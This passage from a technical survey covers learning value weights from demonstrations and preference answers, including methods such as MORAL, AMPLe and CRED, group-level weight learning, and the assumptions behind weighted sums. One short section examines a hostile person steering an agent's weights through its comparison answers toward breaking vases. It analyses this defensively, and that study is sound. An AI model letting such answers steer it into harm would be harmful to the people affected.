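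The experiment used a fixed rule to answer the questions. The rule selected the trajectory that saved more people or, if both saved the same number, the one with more time at the extinguisher. The table compares MORAL with a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues that learns a single reward from comparisons alone.

| | Questions | People saved (out of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
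| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.08 |
| Single-reward method | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.32 |

MORAL saved about as many people as the single-reward method and spent more than three times as long at the extinguisher, with a fortieth of the questions. After ten questions, it already saved everyone consistently but spent less time on the fire. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the single-reward method had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward, though Peschl and colleagues gave it the extra questions to compensate. The results suggest that far fewer questions are needed when the rewards are already available and only the weights are missing.

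No single true weighting produced these 25 answers. The rule puts people strictly first, so no amount of time at the extinguisher makes up for one person. Because a run lasts only 75 steps, any weights that make a person worth more than 75 steps at the extinguisher would produce the same answers.

### Matching a target ratio

The larger test, Delivery, takes place on a 16 × 16 grid with 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has only 50 steps, so it can't do everything. There are two simulated demonstrators. One helps people and the other cleans tiles, and both avoid the vases. Deliveries have a known reward.

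Here the simulated answers favored whichever trajectory came closer to a target ratio, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. Peschl and colleagues ran MORAL with target ratios built from the numbers 1 to 3, asking 25 questions each time. Most of the resulting agents came very close to their targets, and together they covered a wide range of trade-offs, few of which were clearly worse than another.

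No weighted sum with non-negative weights could produce these answers, because they can rank a trajectory above one that does better on all three objectives. With a target of 3:1:1, for example, a trajectory with three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned beats one with four of each, because only the proportions count.

MORAL's weights therefore steered the agent very well towards behaviour that satisfied the answering rule. But neither experiment recovered anyone's true weights, because the answers didn't come from a weighted sum. The experiments are evidence that a person could use questions to adjust an agent, but they provide little evidence about whether the weights describe that person's priorities.

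The single-reward method did worse in Delivery too, even with 5,000 questions. It matched the three targets only loosely, and for two of them it did not learn to spare the vases. Its questions used a different answering rule, which preferred trajectories closer to the totals MORAL had achieved, so this comparison also favours MORAL.

### Chosen questions, random questions and noise

The agents in Delivery came closer to the target as the number of chosen questions grew. They improved much less with random questions, and 50 random questions gave a worse result than 25. Peschl and colleagues suspect this is because MORAL can show only trajectories that the agent currently produces, and most random pairs of these are too similar to reveal much.

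They also replaced some answers with coin tosses. Replacing 10 per cent sharply increased the distance from the target, but further replacements increased it less. Even with 30 per cent random answers, chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. That is encouraging, but people's mistakes are probably more harmful than coin tosses, because someone who misunderstands what "helping" includes will make the same mistake every time.

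### When the person answering wants harm

In another test, the simulated answers always favoured the trajectory with more broken vases, but the agent broke fewer vases as training went on. Both demonstrators avoided vases, so both learned rewards discourage breaking them, and no combination of the two with non-negative weights can reward it.

This protection depends on every reward in the sum being safe. If one demonstrator had been careless with vases, a hostile person could have shifted the weight to that demonstrator's reward. The test also left out the delivery reward, which is unaffected by broken vases. In the main Delivery experiment, agents with more weight on deliveries broke more vases.

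The same property prevents well-meaning corrections. The person answering MORAL's questions can settle disagreements between demonstrators, but can't overrule what the demonstrators have in common. If all the demonstrators share a bad habit, such as walking past anyone in a wheelchair, changing the weights won't remove it.

### How many answers it takes

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, analyse how many noisy comparisons are enough. Although the title refers to learning rewards, their proofs treat the value returns as known and estimate only the weights. They assume that:

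- the answers come from a hidden weighted sum and follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- the possible weights lie within a limited range of directions;
- the value returns of any two trajectories differ by at most a fixed amount;
- the differences between trajectories span all the values, so that any change in the weights would affect at least one comparison.

The last assumption rules out the identifiability problem described earlier, and an observer who designs the questions can often make sure that it holds.

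Under these assumptions, Cherukuri and Lala state that the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to

d log(1/δ) / ε²

where d is the number of values, ε is the acceptable error in the weights and δ is the acceptable probability of missing that target. They also state a lower bound in proportion to d/ε², which would mean that no method can do much better. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers, whereas with perfect answers it takes just one more.

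Neither proof quite supports these statements. In the proof of the upper bound, the error in the weights is the square root of the error in the fit, and the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the error in the fit, so the proof gives 1/ε⁴ instead of the stated 1/ε². The stated rate is probably still right, because it is usual for this type of regression. The proof of the lower bound uses comparisons drawn at random, so it doesn't cover an observer who chooses the questions. Choosing well can greatly reduce the number of comparisons, but probably can't remove the 1/ε², since each noisy answer carries limited information.

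Their tests used simulated answers in very small problems. In one, a thermostat balances energy use against comfort, with true weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The average estimate was 0.232 and 0.768. In a comparison over ten runs, the errors in the two weights added up to 0.136 on average, against 0.139 for ordinary logistic regression. So their method estimated the weights about as accurately as logistic regression, though it also produced a range of policies to choose from.

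### A blunter update for language models

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) applies the halving idea to language models. Its method, AMPLe, estimates how much a user cares about qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour by asking which of two replies the user prefers.

There is a proof that the usual Bradley-Terry update may never find the right weights if the questions are random and the weights have to add up to 1. If users answer more consistently than the model assumes, only larger gaps between the replies' scores can account for it. Extreme weights tend to produce larger gaps, so the estimate drifts towards giving one quality all the weight.

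AMPLe avoids this by ignoring how close each choice was. It multiplies the probability of each weight consistent with the answer by 1 - γ, and that of every other weight by γ, with γ between 0 and 0.5. In the driver example with γ = 0.2, a mistaken first answer leaves a 20 per cent probability on weights above 0.56, whereas simple halving would leave none. If the driver picks the faster route on the next two questions, that probability rises to 51 per cent.

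Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe on simulated users with known weights. With four qualities, it settled on the right weights within about 20 questions when the answers were perfect and within about 40 when they were somewhat noisy. Replies based on its estimates beat replies based on random questions and the usual update 82 per cent of the time. They also beat replies from a version that kept AMPLe's update but chose questions at random 76 per cent of the time, so the choice of questions matters as well as the update.

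In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), AMPLe adapts replies to a user without retraining the model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead use the user's answers to train the model in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*. Automatic checkers score each reply on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and the user's past choices narrow the plausible trade-offs between these scores. The method drops any reply that is worse than another under all the remaining trade-offs, then asks about the pair of replies on which those trade-offs disagree most.

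For the driver, this means never asking about routes that tie outside the range of 0.4 to 0.727. Zhang and colleagues prove that the share of wasted questions shrinks towards zero if inferior replies are always worse by some minimum amount and the questions are informative enough. They report that the method beat strong alternatives with the same number of questions, across several families of language models. The method checks each new answer against earlier ones but doesn't recheck the earlier ones, so an early mistake may be hard to undo.

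### Changing the situation as well as the question

MORAL's questions can cover only what its agent does in one environment. CRED, the method of Tung and colleagues, also redesigns the environment. For a delivery robot, it might change a street from grass to gravel so that two plausible sets of weights lead to visibly different routes. CRED samples several sets of weights from the current distribution, finds a good trajectory for each, and searches for the environment and pair of trajectories that would reveal the most about the weights.

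In simulations with ten artificial users, CRED learned rewards that had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.998 with the true rewards, depending on the task. A method that used only one environment levelled off at a correlation of about 0.6 and ran out of informative questions after roughly eight. This fits the earlier finding that a single environment can leave some weights undetermined no matter how much data it supplies.

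Tung and colleagues also tested CRED with 25 people, who answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The table shows the median correlation between the learned rewards and the intended ones.

| | Moving a cup across a table | Delivering food |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Single environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer, but they were following assigned priorities rather than expressing their own. Tung and colleagues told them to keep the cup away from electronics and the robot off asphalt, and turned these instructions into numerical weights, such as -5 for asphalt and -2 for grass. The study therefore tests how well people can convey a preference they were given, and the "true" weights are one possible translation of that preference into numbers.

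In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) had 28 volunteers each compare 15 pairs of language model replies according to their own preferences, and used the answers to set each person's weights. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised reply to the standard GPT-4o reply 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). In tests with simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

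This is good evidence that a few answers can make a machine more useful to a real person, but much weaker evidence about values. The rewards came from simulated users with different tastes in style, such as formal or informal replies, and the method learned the rewards and weights together. Shenfeld and colleagues note that such a solution isn't unique, because one can mix the rewards and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. So a weight learned this way has no fixed meaning until someone works out what its reward measures.

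### "I can't compare them"

All of these methods require the person to pick a side, yet someone asked to weigh safety against speed may feel unable to choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers: A is better, B is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

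| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A is better | Half the sum of A's leads over B on all the values |
| B is better | The same number with the opposite sign |
| Equally good | α |
| Can't compare | γ√d × (standard deviation of A's leads) + β |

Here, a lead is how much better A is on one value, in units of how much the person cares. It is negative if A is worse. The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and d is the number of values.

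A driver has weights of 20 on efficiency and 10 on sustainability, and one road is 0.4 better on efficiency and 0.4 worse on sustainability. The leads are 8 and -4, so under the Bradley-Terry model the driver picks this road 98 per cent of the time. In the four-answer model with α and γ at 1 and β at 0, the driver almost always answers "can't compare", because the road is much better on one value and much worse on the other, and an observer who forces a choice would never discover this.

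Drago and colleagues also work out what the observer could learn from unlimited answers of this kind if the values themselves were unknown. The answers determine only the sum of the values, not each one. With two values, the observer can't tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of values would produce the same answers. The observer therefore needs a source for the value rewards other than comparisons of overall quality. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to provide one by stating the weights in each question and learning the rewards from the answers, but this method doesn't use the person's own weights.

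### When the answers shift

Moral questions may be a particularly hard case for active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. Someone who has never thought about this may change their mind during the first few questions, use a rule that isn't a weighted sum, or give different answers to similar cases.

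They simulated people with each of these problems and compared two active methods with random questions:

- **Changing preferences.** With few features per patient, the better active method recovered quickly after a change. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questions, or did worse, because they chose later questions on the basis of outdated answers.
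- **The wrong kind of model.** If the simulated person followed something like a decision tree and the method assumed a weighted sum, the choice of questions made little difference when the mismatch was large.
- **Inconsistent answers.** Active learning still helped if the errors were concentrated in close calls, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If the person's weights themselves varied from one question to the next, it helped only when the variation was small.

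After the driver slips on the first question, the observer settles on the range below 0.56 and asks every later question inside it, so no answer can directly contradict the mistake. A random question might tie at 0.62, and the driver would probably pick the faster route, which the observer's range rules out. It is therefore worth occasionally asking questions whose answers the observer already seems to know, and repeating an early question near the end.

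## Recovering weights for several people

An observer who watches several drivers can fit one set of weights to everyone, a separate set to each driver, or one set to each group of similar drivers. A single set uses every trip to estimate the same few weights, but it assumes that the drivers roughly agree. Separate sets avoid that assumption but need a lot of data on each driver. For the inconsistent driver with three routes, a year of daily trips gave a typical error of about 0.03 in the efficiency weight. Nine trips would give an error of about 0.2, which is too large to tell most drivers apart.

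Pooling can fail badly when people disagree. Suppose all drivers follow the maximum-entropy model, but half care only about efficiency (weights of 10 and 0) and half only about sustainability (0 and 10).

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Country road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency drivers | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Sustainability drivers | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| All drivers | 48% | 8% | 44% |

If the observer treats all these trips as one driver's, the best-fitting weights are about -9.4 for efficiency and -5.7 for sustainability. These weights describe someone who wants slow, wasteful trips, and nobody in the group does. They are negative because route 2, a compromise, is the least popular of the three routes, and no positive weights can produce that result. If the observer rules out negative weights, the best-fitting weights are about 0.17 for efficiency and 0 for sustainability, which describe someone who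 picks a route almost at random.

Averaging the two groups' weights gives a very different answer. The averages are 5 and 5, which make route 2 the best choice.

### Like-minded teachers

Pooling is easier to defend when people differ only slightly. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, analyse this case. They assume that there is one shared set of weights w*, and that each demonstrator, or teacher, has weights

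wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is a random deviation. The deviations of different teachers are independent and follow the same distribution. Each teacher follows the best policy for their own weights, and the observer sees one trajectory from each. The aim is to find a policy that does well by the shared weights, which nobody observes.

Their argument has two steps. The first compares the learned policy with a benchmark that picks a teacher at random and copies that teacher for a whole trajectory. With enough teachers, the average totals in the data come close to the benchmark's value returns. An observer can then run Abbeel and Ng's algorithm or the maximum-entropy model on the pooled data, and both match these averages. As with a single demonstrator, the learned policy therefore gets nearly the same total as the benchmark under the shared weights.

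The number of teachers that guarantees this is

n = 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε² (1 - γ)²)

where d is the number of values, ε is the acceptable error in the weighted total, δ is the acceptable probability of a larger error, and γ is the discount factor. Take three values, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5 per cent risk of missing the target. Weighted totals can then lie between about -17 and 17, and an error of at most 1 requires about 80,000 teachers, with 38 steps from each. Fewer would probably do in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the number may be large, and point to an earlier project that collected judgements on ethical dilemmas from 1.3 million people.

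The second step is to work out how good it is to copy a random teacher. A teacher whose weights are close to the shared ones can't choose a policy that is much worse by the shared weights, because a small difference in weights only changes choices between policies with nearly equal totals. Suppose the shared weights are 0.6 for efficiency and 0.4 for sustainability. Route 2 is best, with a total of -1.74, against -1.84 for the country road and -1.88 for route 1. If the teachers' efficiency weights are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.75, 92 per cent of them take route 2, and the average total under the shared weights is -1.75. If the spread is from 0.3 to 0.9, only 55 per cent take route 2, and the average falls to -1.80.

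Adding teachers doesn't close this gap, because new teachers deviate as much as the old ones. The general bound on the gap grows with the size of the deviations and in proportion to the number of values, and an example in the paper shows that the gap can grow that fast. So the pooled policy is nearly optimal only if the deviations are small.

The guarantee also covers only the policy. In the example with the wider spread, fitting the maximum-entropy model to the pooled trips gives an efficiency weight of 0.66 after rescaling, although the shared weight is 0.6.

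Noothigattu and colleagues justify assuming a shared set of weights with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make slips when tired or distracted, and people may likewise share moral rules that they apply imperfectly. This seems plausible for a driver who forgets to give way, but less so for a disagreement about how much time to give up for the climate, where both sides would defend their choices after thinking them over.

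The assumption fails for the two camps of drivers. If we treat them as deviating from shared weights of 5 and 5, each deviation is as large as the weight itself. The bound on the gap also assumes that deviations on different values are independent, but every driver who is above average on one value is below average on the other. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that a combined policy may not be coherent if people's rewards differ wildly, and that learning from a group whose values don't centre on a reasonable moral system may lead to undesirable behaviour.

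### When the best option is unpopular

Even if the assumption holds, the observer may be unable to find the best policy. An example from the same paper has three options and two values. The first option scores 0.5 on both values, and each of the others scores 1 on one value and slightly below zero on the other. The shared weights are equal, so the first option is best. But only teachers whose own weights are fairly balanced prefer it, and random deviations push many teachers towards one of the other two. The scores can be chosen so that each option is the favourite of exactly a third of the teachers.

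Noothigattu and colleagues then add two more values with the same pattern of scores but a different moderate option. Whether the teachers share weights on the first two values or on the last two, they split into thirds, but the best option differs. No amount of data could distinguish the two cases, so no method is guaranteed to do better than copying a random teacher. Noothigattu and colleagues write that they had tried hard to prove the opposite.

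They did find a way to do better in a simpler setting, with a single choice and deviations that follow a bell curve. The method searches for the shared weights that would produce the observed share of teachers choosing each option. In tests with 500 simulated teachers, picking the most popular option failed when the best option was clearly less popular than the others. The new method still found the best option in many of these cases, and became unreliable only when hardly any teachers chose that option or the deviations were very large.

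### One set of weights per person

Another approach is to let the weights differ between people but share the value rewards. An observer who doesn't know the value rewards can try to learn both at once. Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, apply a technique that splits one table of numbers into the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. In this setting, the split has the form

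R = W V

R contains each person's total reward, with one row per person and one column for each action in each state. W contains each person's weights, and V contains the value rewards. A follow-up, *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also estimates weights and rewards together. It criticises earlier methods for either taking the rewards as known or ignoring the constraints on the weights, and reports better estimates on basic benchmark problems.

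Many different splits give the same R, a difficulty that Shenfeld and colleagues also noted for language models. Suppose one driver has weights of 2/3 on efficiency and 1/3 on sustainability, and another has 1/3 and 2/3. If we define "haste" as 2/3 efficiency plus 1/3 sustainability, and "thrift" as 1/3 efficiency plus 2/3 sustainability, then the first driver has weights of 1 and 0 on these new values, and the second has 0 and 1. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour on every road, but in the first the drivers balance two shared values differently, while in the second each driver cares about something that the other ignores.

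The usual constraints don't help here, because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1 in both descriptions. In general, for any invertible matrix A,

W V = (W A)(A⁻¹ V)

so the observer can mix the value rewards and undo the mixing in the weights. Observing more people rules out some of these splits. A third driver who cares only about efficiency would need weights of 2 on haste and -1 on thrift, so that description fails if weights can't be negative. But the observer could still use efficiency and thrift as the two values, with weights of 1/2 and 1/2 for the first driver, 0 and 1 for the second, and 1 and 0 for the third.

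To settle on one split, the observer needs other information, such as what each value means or what some people's weights are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Diverse Experts*, use the second kind. Their method infers a separate list of value rewards for each expert and penalises differences between the lists, which they call reward consensus. The penalty pushes the differences between experts into the weights. Consensus alone would not settle the split, because every expert's list could contain the same rewards for haste and thrift. But some demonstrations also come with labels for the expert's preferences, and a second network predicts the missing labels.

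If the observer knows both drivers' total rewards and weights, the observer can solve two equations for the efficiency and sustainability of each road. Yang and colleagues report that their method comes close to the experts' performance when every demonstration has a label, and stays competitive when labels are few and noisy. With full labels, however, the method takes the weights as input rather than recovering them.

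The earlier example of the bonus for crossing a bridge showed that even a person's total reward is uncertain. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by assuming that, in every state, a chosen average of the rewards for the available actions equals a known number, which is the same for everyone. In a simple version, one particular action always has a reward of zero. Under this assumption, only one reward function fits each person's noisy choices exactly. The assumption may be false, for instance in a burning building, where every available action may be bad for safety.

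Their method describes people's action probabilities with a few shared patterns and gives each person a coefficient for each pattern. It can make predictions about a train line that a commuter never uses, as long as other commuters' trips reveal the patterns involved. The running time of the slowest step depends on the number of patterns, not the number of people. In their experiments, doubling the number of people increased the total running time by about 16 per cent, and with 128 people the method was up to 13 times faster than fitting each person separately.

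Tran and colleagues want to predict how people would respond to a change, such as the closure of a train line. The patterns don't have to mean anything for that purpose, so someone would have to work out what each one measures before treating the coefficients as weights on ethical values.

### Grouping people by their weights

Learning one set of weights per group is a compromise between one set for everyone and one set per person. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, proposed an early method that fits several reward functions to a set of demonstrations without fixing their number in advance. *LiMIIRL* (2021) finds different driving styles in a large collection of real GPS records. Its example is taxi drivers who take different routes between the same two places because one passenger wants the cheapest trip and another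 the fastest. So a group may consist of trips rather than people, and the same person can belong to several groups.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) group people by their weights on named values. Each person compares pairs of trajectories, saying which one serves a given value better and which one they prefer overall. The answers about single values provide the information missing from R = W V, because they link each value reward to a named value.

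The method begins by fitting groups to a fixed set of answers. It then repeats these steps:

1. Assign each person to the group whose weights reproduce most of that person's overall preferences.
2. Adjust the value rewards and each group's weights to fit the answers better, using the Bradley-Terry model. Agreement with the answers about single values takes priority over agreement with overall preferences. An extra term pushes the groups apart, and groups merge if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
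3. Train one policy that takes weights as input. Entering a group's weights produces the behaviour that suits that group.
4. Ask a random selection of people about trajectories that this policy has recently produced, add their answers to the data, and return to step 1.

Steps 1 and 2 can get stuck because a poor grouping leads to poor weights, which lead to the same poor grouping. The initial fit therefore keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes randomly adds or removes a group in one of them.

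In MORAL, Peschl and colleagues use one person's answers to combine several demonstrators' rewards. Here, by contrast, each person answers only for themselves, and each group gets its own policy.

### Tests on simulated societies

There were two tests, both with simulated people. One used a smaller version of the firefighter simulation, with 400 states and five actions. It had 15 firefighters, three for each of five sets of weights. The other test used the self-driving car that has to balance achievement, safety and comfort. That test had 28 people, two for each of 14 sets of weights.

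The main method for comparison was PbMORL, which learns value rewards from preferences but doesn't group people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore gave it 15 or 28 evenly spaced sets of weights and matched each person to the best set. The table shows how often the weights of a person's group predicted that person's preferences on comparisons that were not in the initial data, averaged over ten runs.

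| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping with new questions | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Grouping without new questions | 0.915 | 0.771 |

The new method did clearly better with the firefighters and slightly better with the car. Without the new questions in step 4 (last row), it still predicted 91.5 per cent of the firefighters' preferences, but the policies trained on its rewards were useless. Those rewards were good enough to judge most of the recorded trajectories, but training a policy to maximise them favours the actions that score highest, including actions whose scores are wrong.

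The method can also predict well without finding the right number of groups. It found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six in the car test, which had 14 sets of weights. Many of those sets probably lead to nearly the same preferences. Sometimes the method also found two groups with different weights but the same policy.

All the simulated people were given linear weights, and they all agreed on what the values meant. The tests therefore show that the method can find groups of this kind when they exist, but not whether real people form such groups. With the published settings, each simulated firefighter also judged about 88,000 pairs of trajectories, both overall and on each value, which is far more than a real person could do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer questions.

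### 388 train passengers

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), used existing survey data from real people in Switzerland. In nine comparisons each, 388 people said which of two train routes they preferred, giving 3,492 choices. Each is a single choice, not a sequence of actions, so the study tests the grouping and the weights but not the recovery of weights from trajectories.

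The survey described each route by its travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that people valued time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort, and defined these values themselves. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of comparisons where one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, this rule did not constrain how the method scored comfort.

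With everyone in one group, the method reproduced an average of 80.7 per cent of each person's choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. These passengers very likely cared about time or money too. The researchers suspect that the method exploited the comparisons in which comfort had no fixed meaning.

With three groups, agreement rose to 84.5 per cent:

| People (average) | Time weight | Cost weight | Comfort weight | Agreement |
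|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The improvement is about one extra choice for every three people. Some of it may be luck, because the method assigns each person to the group that best fits their nine choices, and the study doesn't describe a test on choices not used in the fitting.

Trip purposes are better evidence that the groups are real, since the method didn't use them. In the group that cares most about time, 23 per cent of people were on business trips, compared with 9 per cent overall. In the group that cares most about cost, 16 per cent were going shopping, compared with 8 per cent overall. But this also suggests that the weights partly describe the trip rather than the person. The same person may belong to the time group on a business trip, when an employer pays for the ticket, and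 to the cost group on a shopping trip.

The weights also depended heavily on how strictly the method enforced the meanings of the values. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues removed the mechanism that gives these meanings priority, a model with a single group reproduced 89.5 per cent of choices, more than a model with three groups had reproduced with the mechanism in place. The weights changed from almost entirely comfort to 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort. But the "time" score now matched the researchers' definition of time efficiency in only 64 per cent of comparisons, so it's unclear what a weight of 0.15 on it means.

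A network of the same size that did not use the values reproduced 96.4 per cent of choices. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are too complex to represent as a weighted sum of simple values. They may be right, but a flexible network can also partly memorise the choices it is trained on.

Fixing which option is better on each value still leaves a lot open, as a small example in the study's supplement shows. Someone prefers option A to option B, and option B to option C. On the first value, A is best and B is worst. On the second value, B is best and A is worst. Here are two ways to score the options that both respect these rankings:

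| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of scores | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Second set of scores | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.7 |

With the first set, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the person's preferences. With the second set, no weights work, because preferring A to B requires a larger weight on the first value and preferring B to C requires a larger weight on the second.

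This is why the method learns the scores and the weights together. When the researchers fixed the scores before fitting a single set of weights, agreement fell from 80.7 to 75.0 per cent. But learning both together can produce scores that make a weighted sum fit, so a good fit is weaker evidence that people weigh their values this way.

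## What a weighted sum assumes about trade-offs between values

All the methods described so far assume that people add up their values at fixed rates. This combines several assumptions, and each can be false even if the others are true. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesize that a weighted sum can reproduce the results of people's deliberation closely enough, but they don't suggest that people deliberate by adding up scores. They plan to test this hypothesis in real settings.

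### A weight is an exchange rate

As the earlier mining example suggested, the weights determine how much gain on one value makes up for a loss on another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as this gain.

The rate at which people would trade one value for another is different from how important they consider each value. Most people would say that health is more important than money, but few would pay a month's wages to avoid a cold. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, observes that people find general statements about importance surprisingly easy to make, without thinking much about the amounts of health or money at stake.

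How much a value influences a choice depends on its weight and on how much the options differ on that value. The driver's three routes range from -2.4 to -1.8 on efficiency and from -2.0 to -1.0 on sustainability. With weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability, the weighted difference between the best and worst routes is 1.2 points on efficiency and 1.0 on sustainability. So the two values have nearly the same influence on the driver's choice, although efficiency has twice the weight.

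Decision analysts often rescale each value so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. A value's weight should then grow when its range grows. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* tested whether people adjust their weights like this. Baron describes a version in which people compared jobs with salaries of $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of holiday. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so its weight relative to salary should roughly double. People who rated importance directly didn't change their weights at all. People did better when they compared specific ranges, for example by judging the difference between 5 and 25 days of holiday to be worth a fifth of the difference in salary.

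Inferring weights from behaviour avoids this mistake, because people's choices respond to actual amounts. But people can still make it when they check the inferred weights. A driver told that their weight on efficiency is 0.67 will probably consider whether efficiency matters to them in general. An exchange rate in minutes per litre of fuel would be easier to judge.

### Constant prices and unlimited compensation

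A weighted sum assumes that one value trades for another at the same rate, however much of each someone already has. Suppose each security camera a school installs adds 2 points of safety and removes 1 point of privacy. If the first camera is worth installing, so is the twentieth, even though the pupils have hardly any privacy left by then. Most people would want more safety in return as their privacy ran out. If the school stops at five cameras, an observer who assumes fixed weights has to conclude that it was indifferent between installing and not installing each one.

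A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one value makes up for any loss of another. If a surgeon puts a weight of 1,000 on getting a patient's consent and 1 on saving time, then saving one unit of time justifies a 1-in-2,000 chance of operating without consent. A surgeon who gives consent strict priority would never accept that risk to save time, because time would matter only when choosing between options that are equally good on consent.

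Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward can represent strict priority, except in trivial cases. More generally, if a rule ranks policies by their value returns and a single reward for each action in each state produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the value rewards produces it too. A single reward therefore also cannot represent the rule of bringing one value up to an acceptable level before maximising another, or the rule of making the lowest-scoring value as high as possible.

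Their theorem requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had earlier found a finite weight that made fully ethical behaviour the best policy in a particular game. The two results are compatible because, among the other policies, enough extra points can still make up for less ethical behaviour under that weight.

Strict priority among values is hard to live by. Driving to the cinema slightly raises the risk of killing someone, so a person who gave other people's lives strict priority would stay at home. Many people who call a value absolute would probably trade some of it for a large enough gain in another, and a weighted sum can represent that with a large weight.

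### When one value changes the worth of another

In a weighted sum, a point of freedom is worth the same whether or not the person who has it is safe. Imagine a carer who looks after a man with dementia and wants him to be both safe and free. Each value has a score from 0 to 1. The carer might think that freedom does the man little good if he is in constant danger, and that safety does him little good if he is locked in. One formula for this is

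utility = 0.3 × safety + 0.3 × freedom + 0.4 × safety × freedom

where utility is a number that is higher for outcomes the carer prefers. The last term rewards having both values together. Because of it, full freedom adds 0.7 to the utility when the man is completely safe, but only 0.3 when he isn't safe at all.

Decision analysts have worked out when a plain sum is good enough. The theory fills much of Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of a book on the subject, and Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives a short version. It relies on two conditions:

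- **Preferential independence.** The trade-off between two values doesn't depend on the level of the others. This fails for an ambulance driver who will give up much more comfort for speed when the patient's life is in danger.
- **Utility independence.** Choices between gambles on one value don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, if the carer prefers half freedom for certain to a coin toss between full freedom and none, that preference must be the same at every level of safety.

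Suppose there are at least three values. One of them is utility independent of the rest, and every pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the remaining values. Keeney's theorem then says that utility has one of two forms, a sum or a product:

u = k1 u1 + ... + km um

1 + k u = (1 + k k1 u1) × ... × (1 + k km um)

Here u1 to um are curves that turn the level of each value into a number from 0 to 1. The constants k1 to km lie between 0 and 1, and k measures how strongly the values interact. With only two values, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other. The sum applies if k1 to km add up to 1, and the product applies otherwise. The carer's constants add up to 0.6, so the product applies, and with k at about 4.4 it expands to the formula above.

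So even a person who meets both conditions may not have additive values. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* supplies a further condition, which is indifference between certain pairs of gambles. For the carer, one such pair would be:

- a coin toss between full safety with full freedom and neither;
- a coin toss between full safety with no freedom and full freedom with no safety.

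Both gambles give an even chance of full safety and an even chance of full freedom, so any weighted sum of the two values gives them the same score. But the carer rates the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.3.

Linear scalarization is even stricter than the additive form because it requires u1 to um to be straight lines. The additive form also allows curves, so the gain in other values needed to offset a further loss of privacy can rise as the school installs more cameras.

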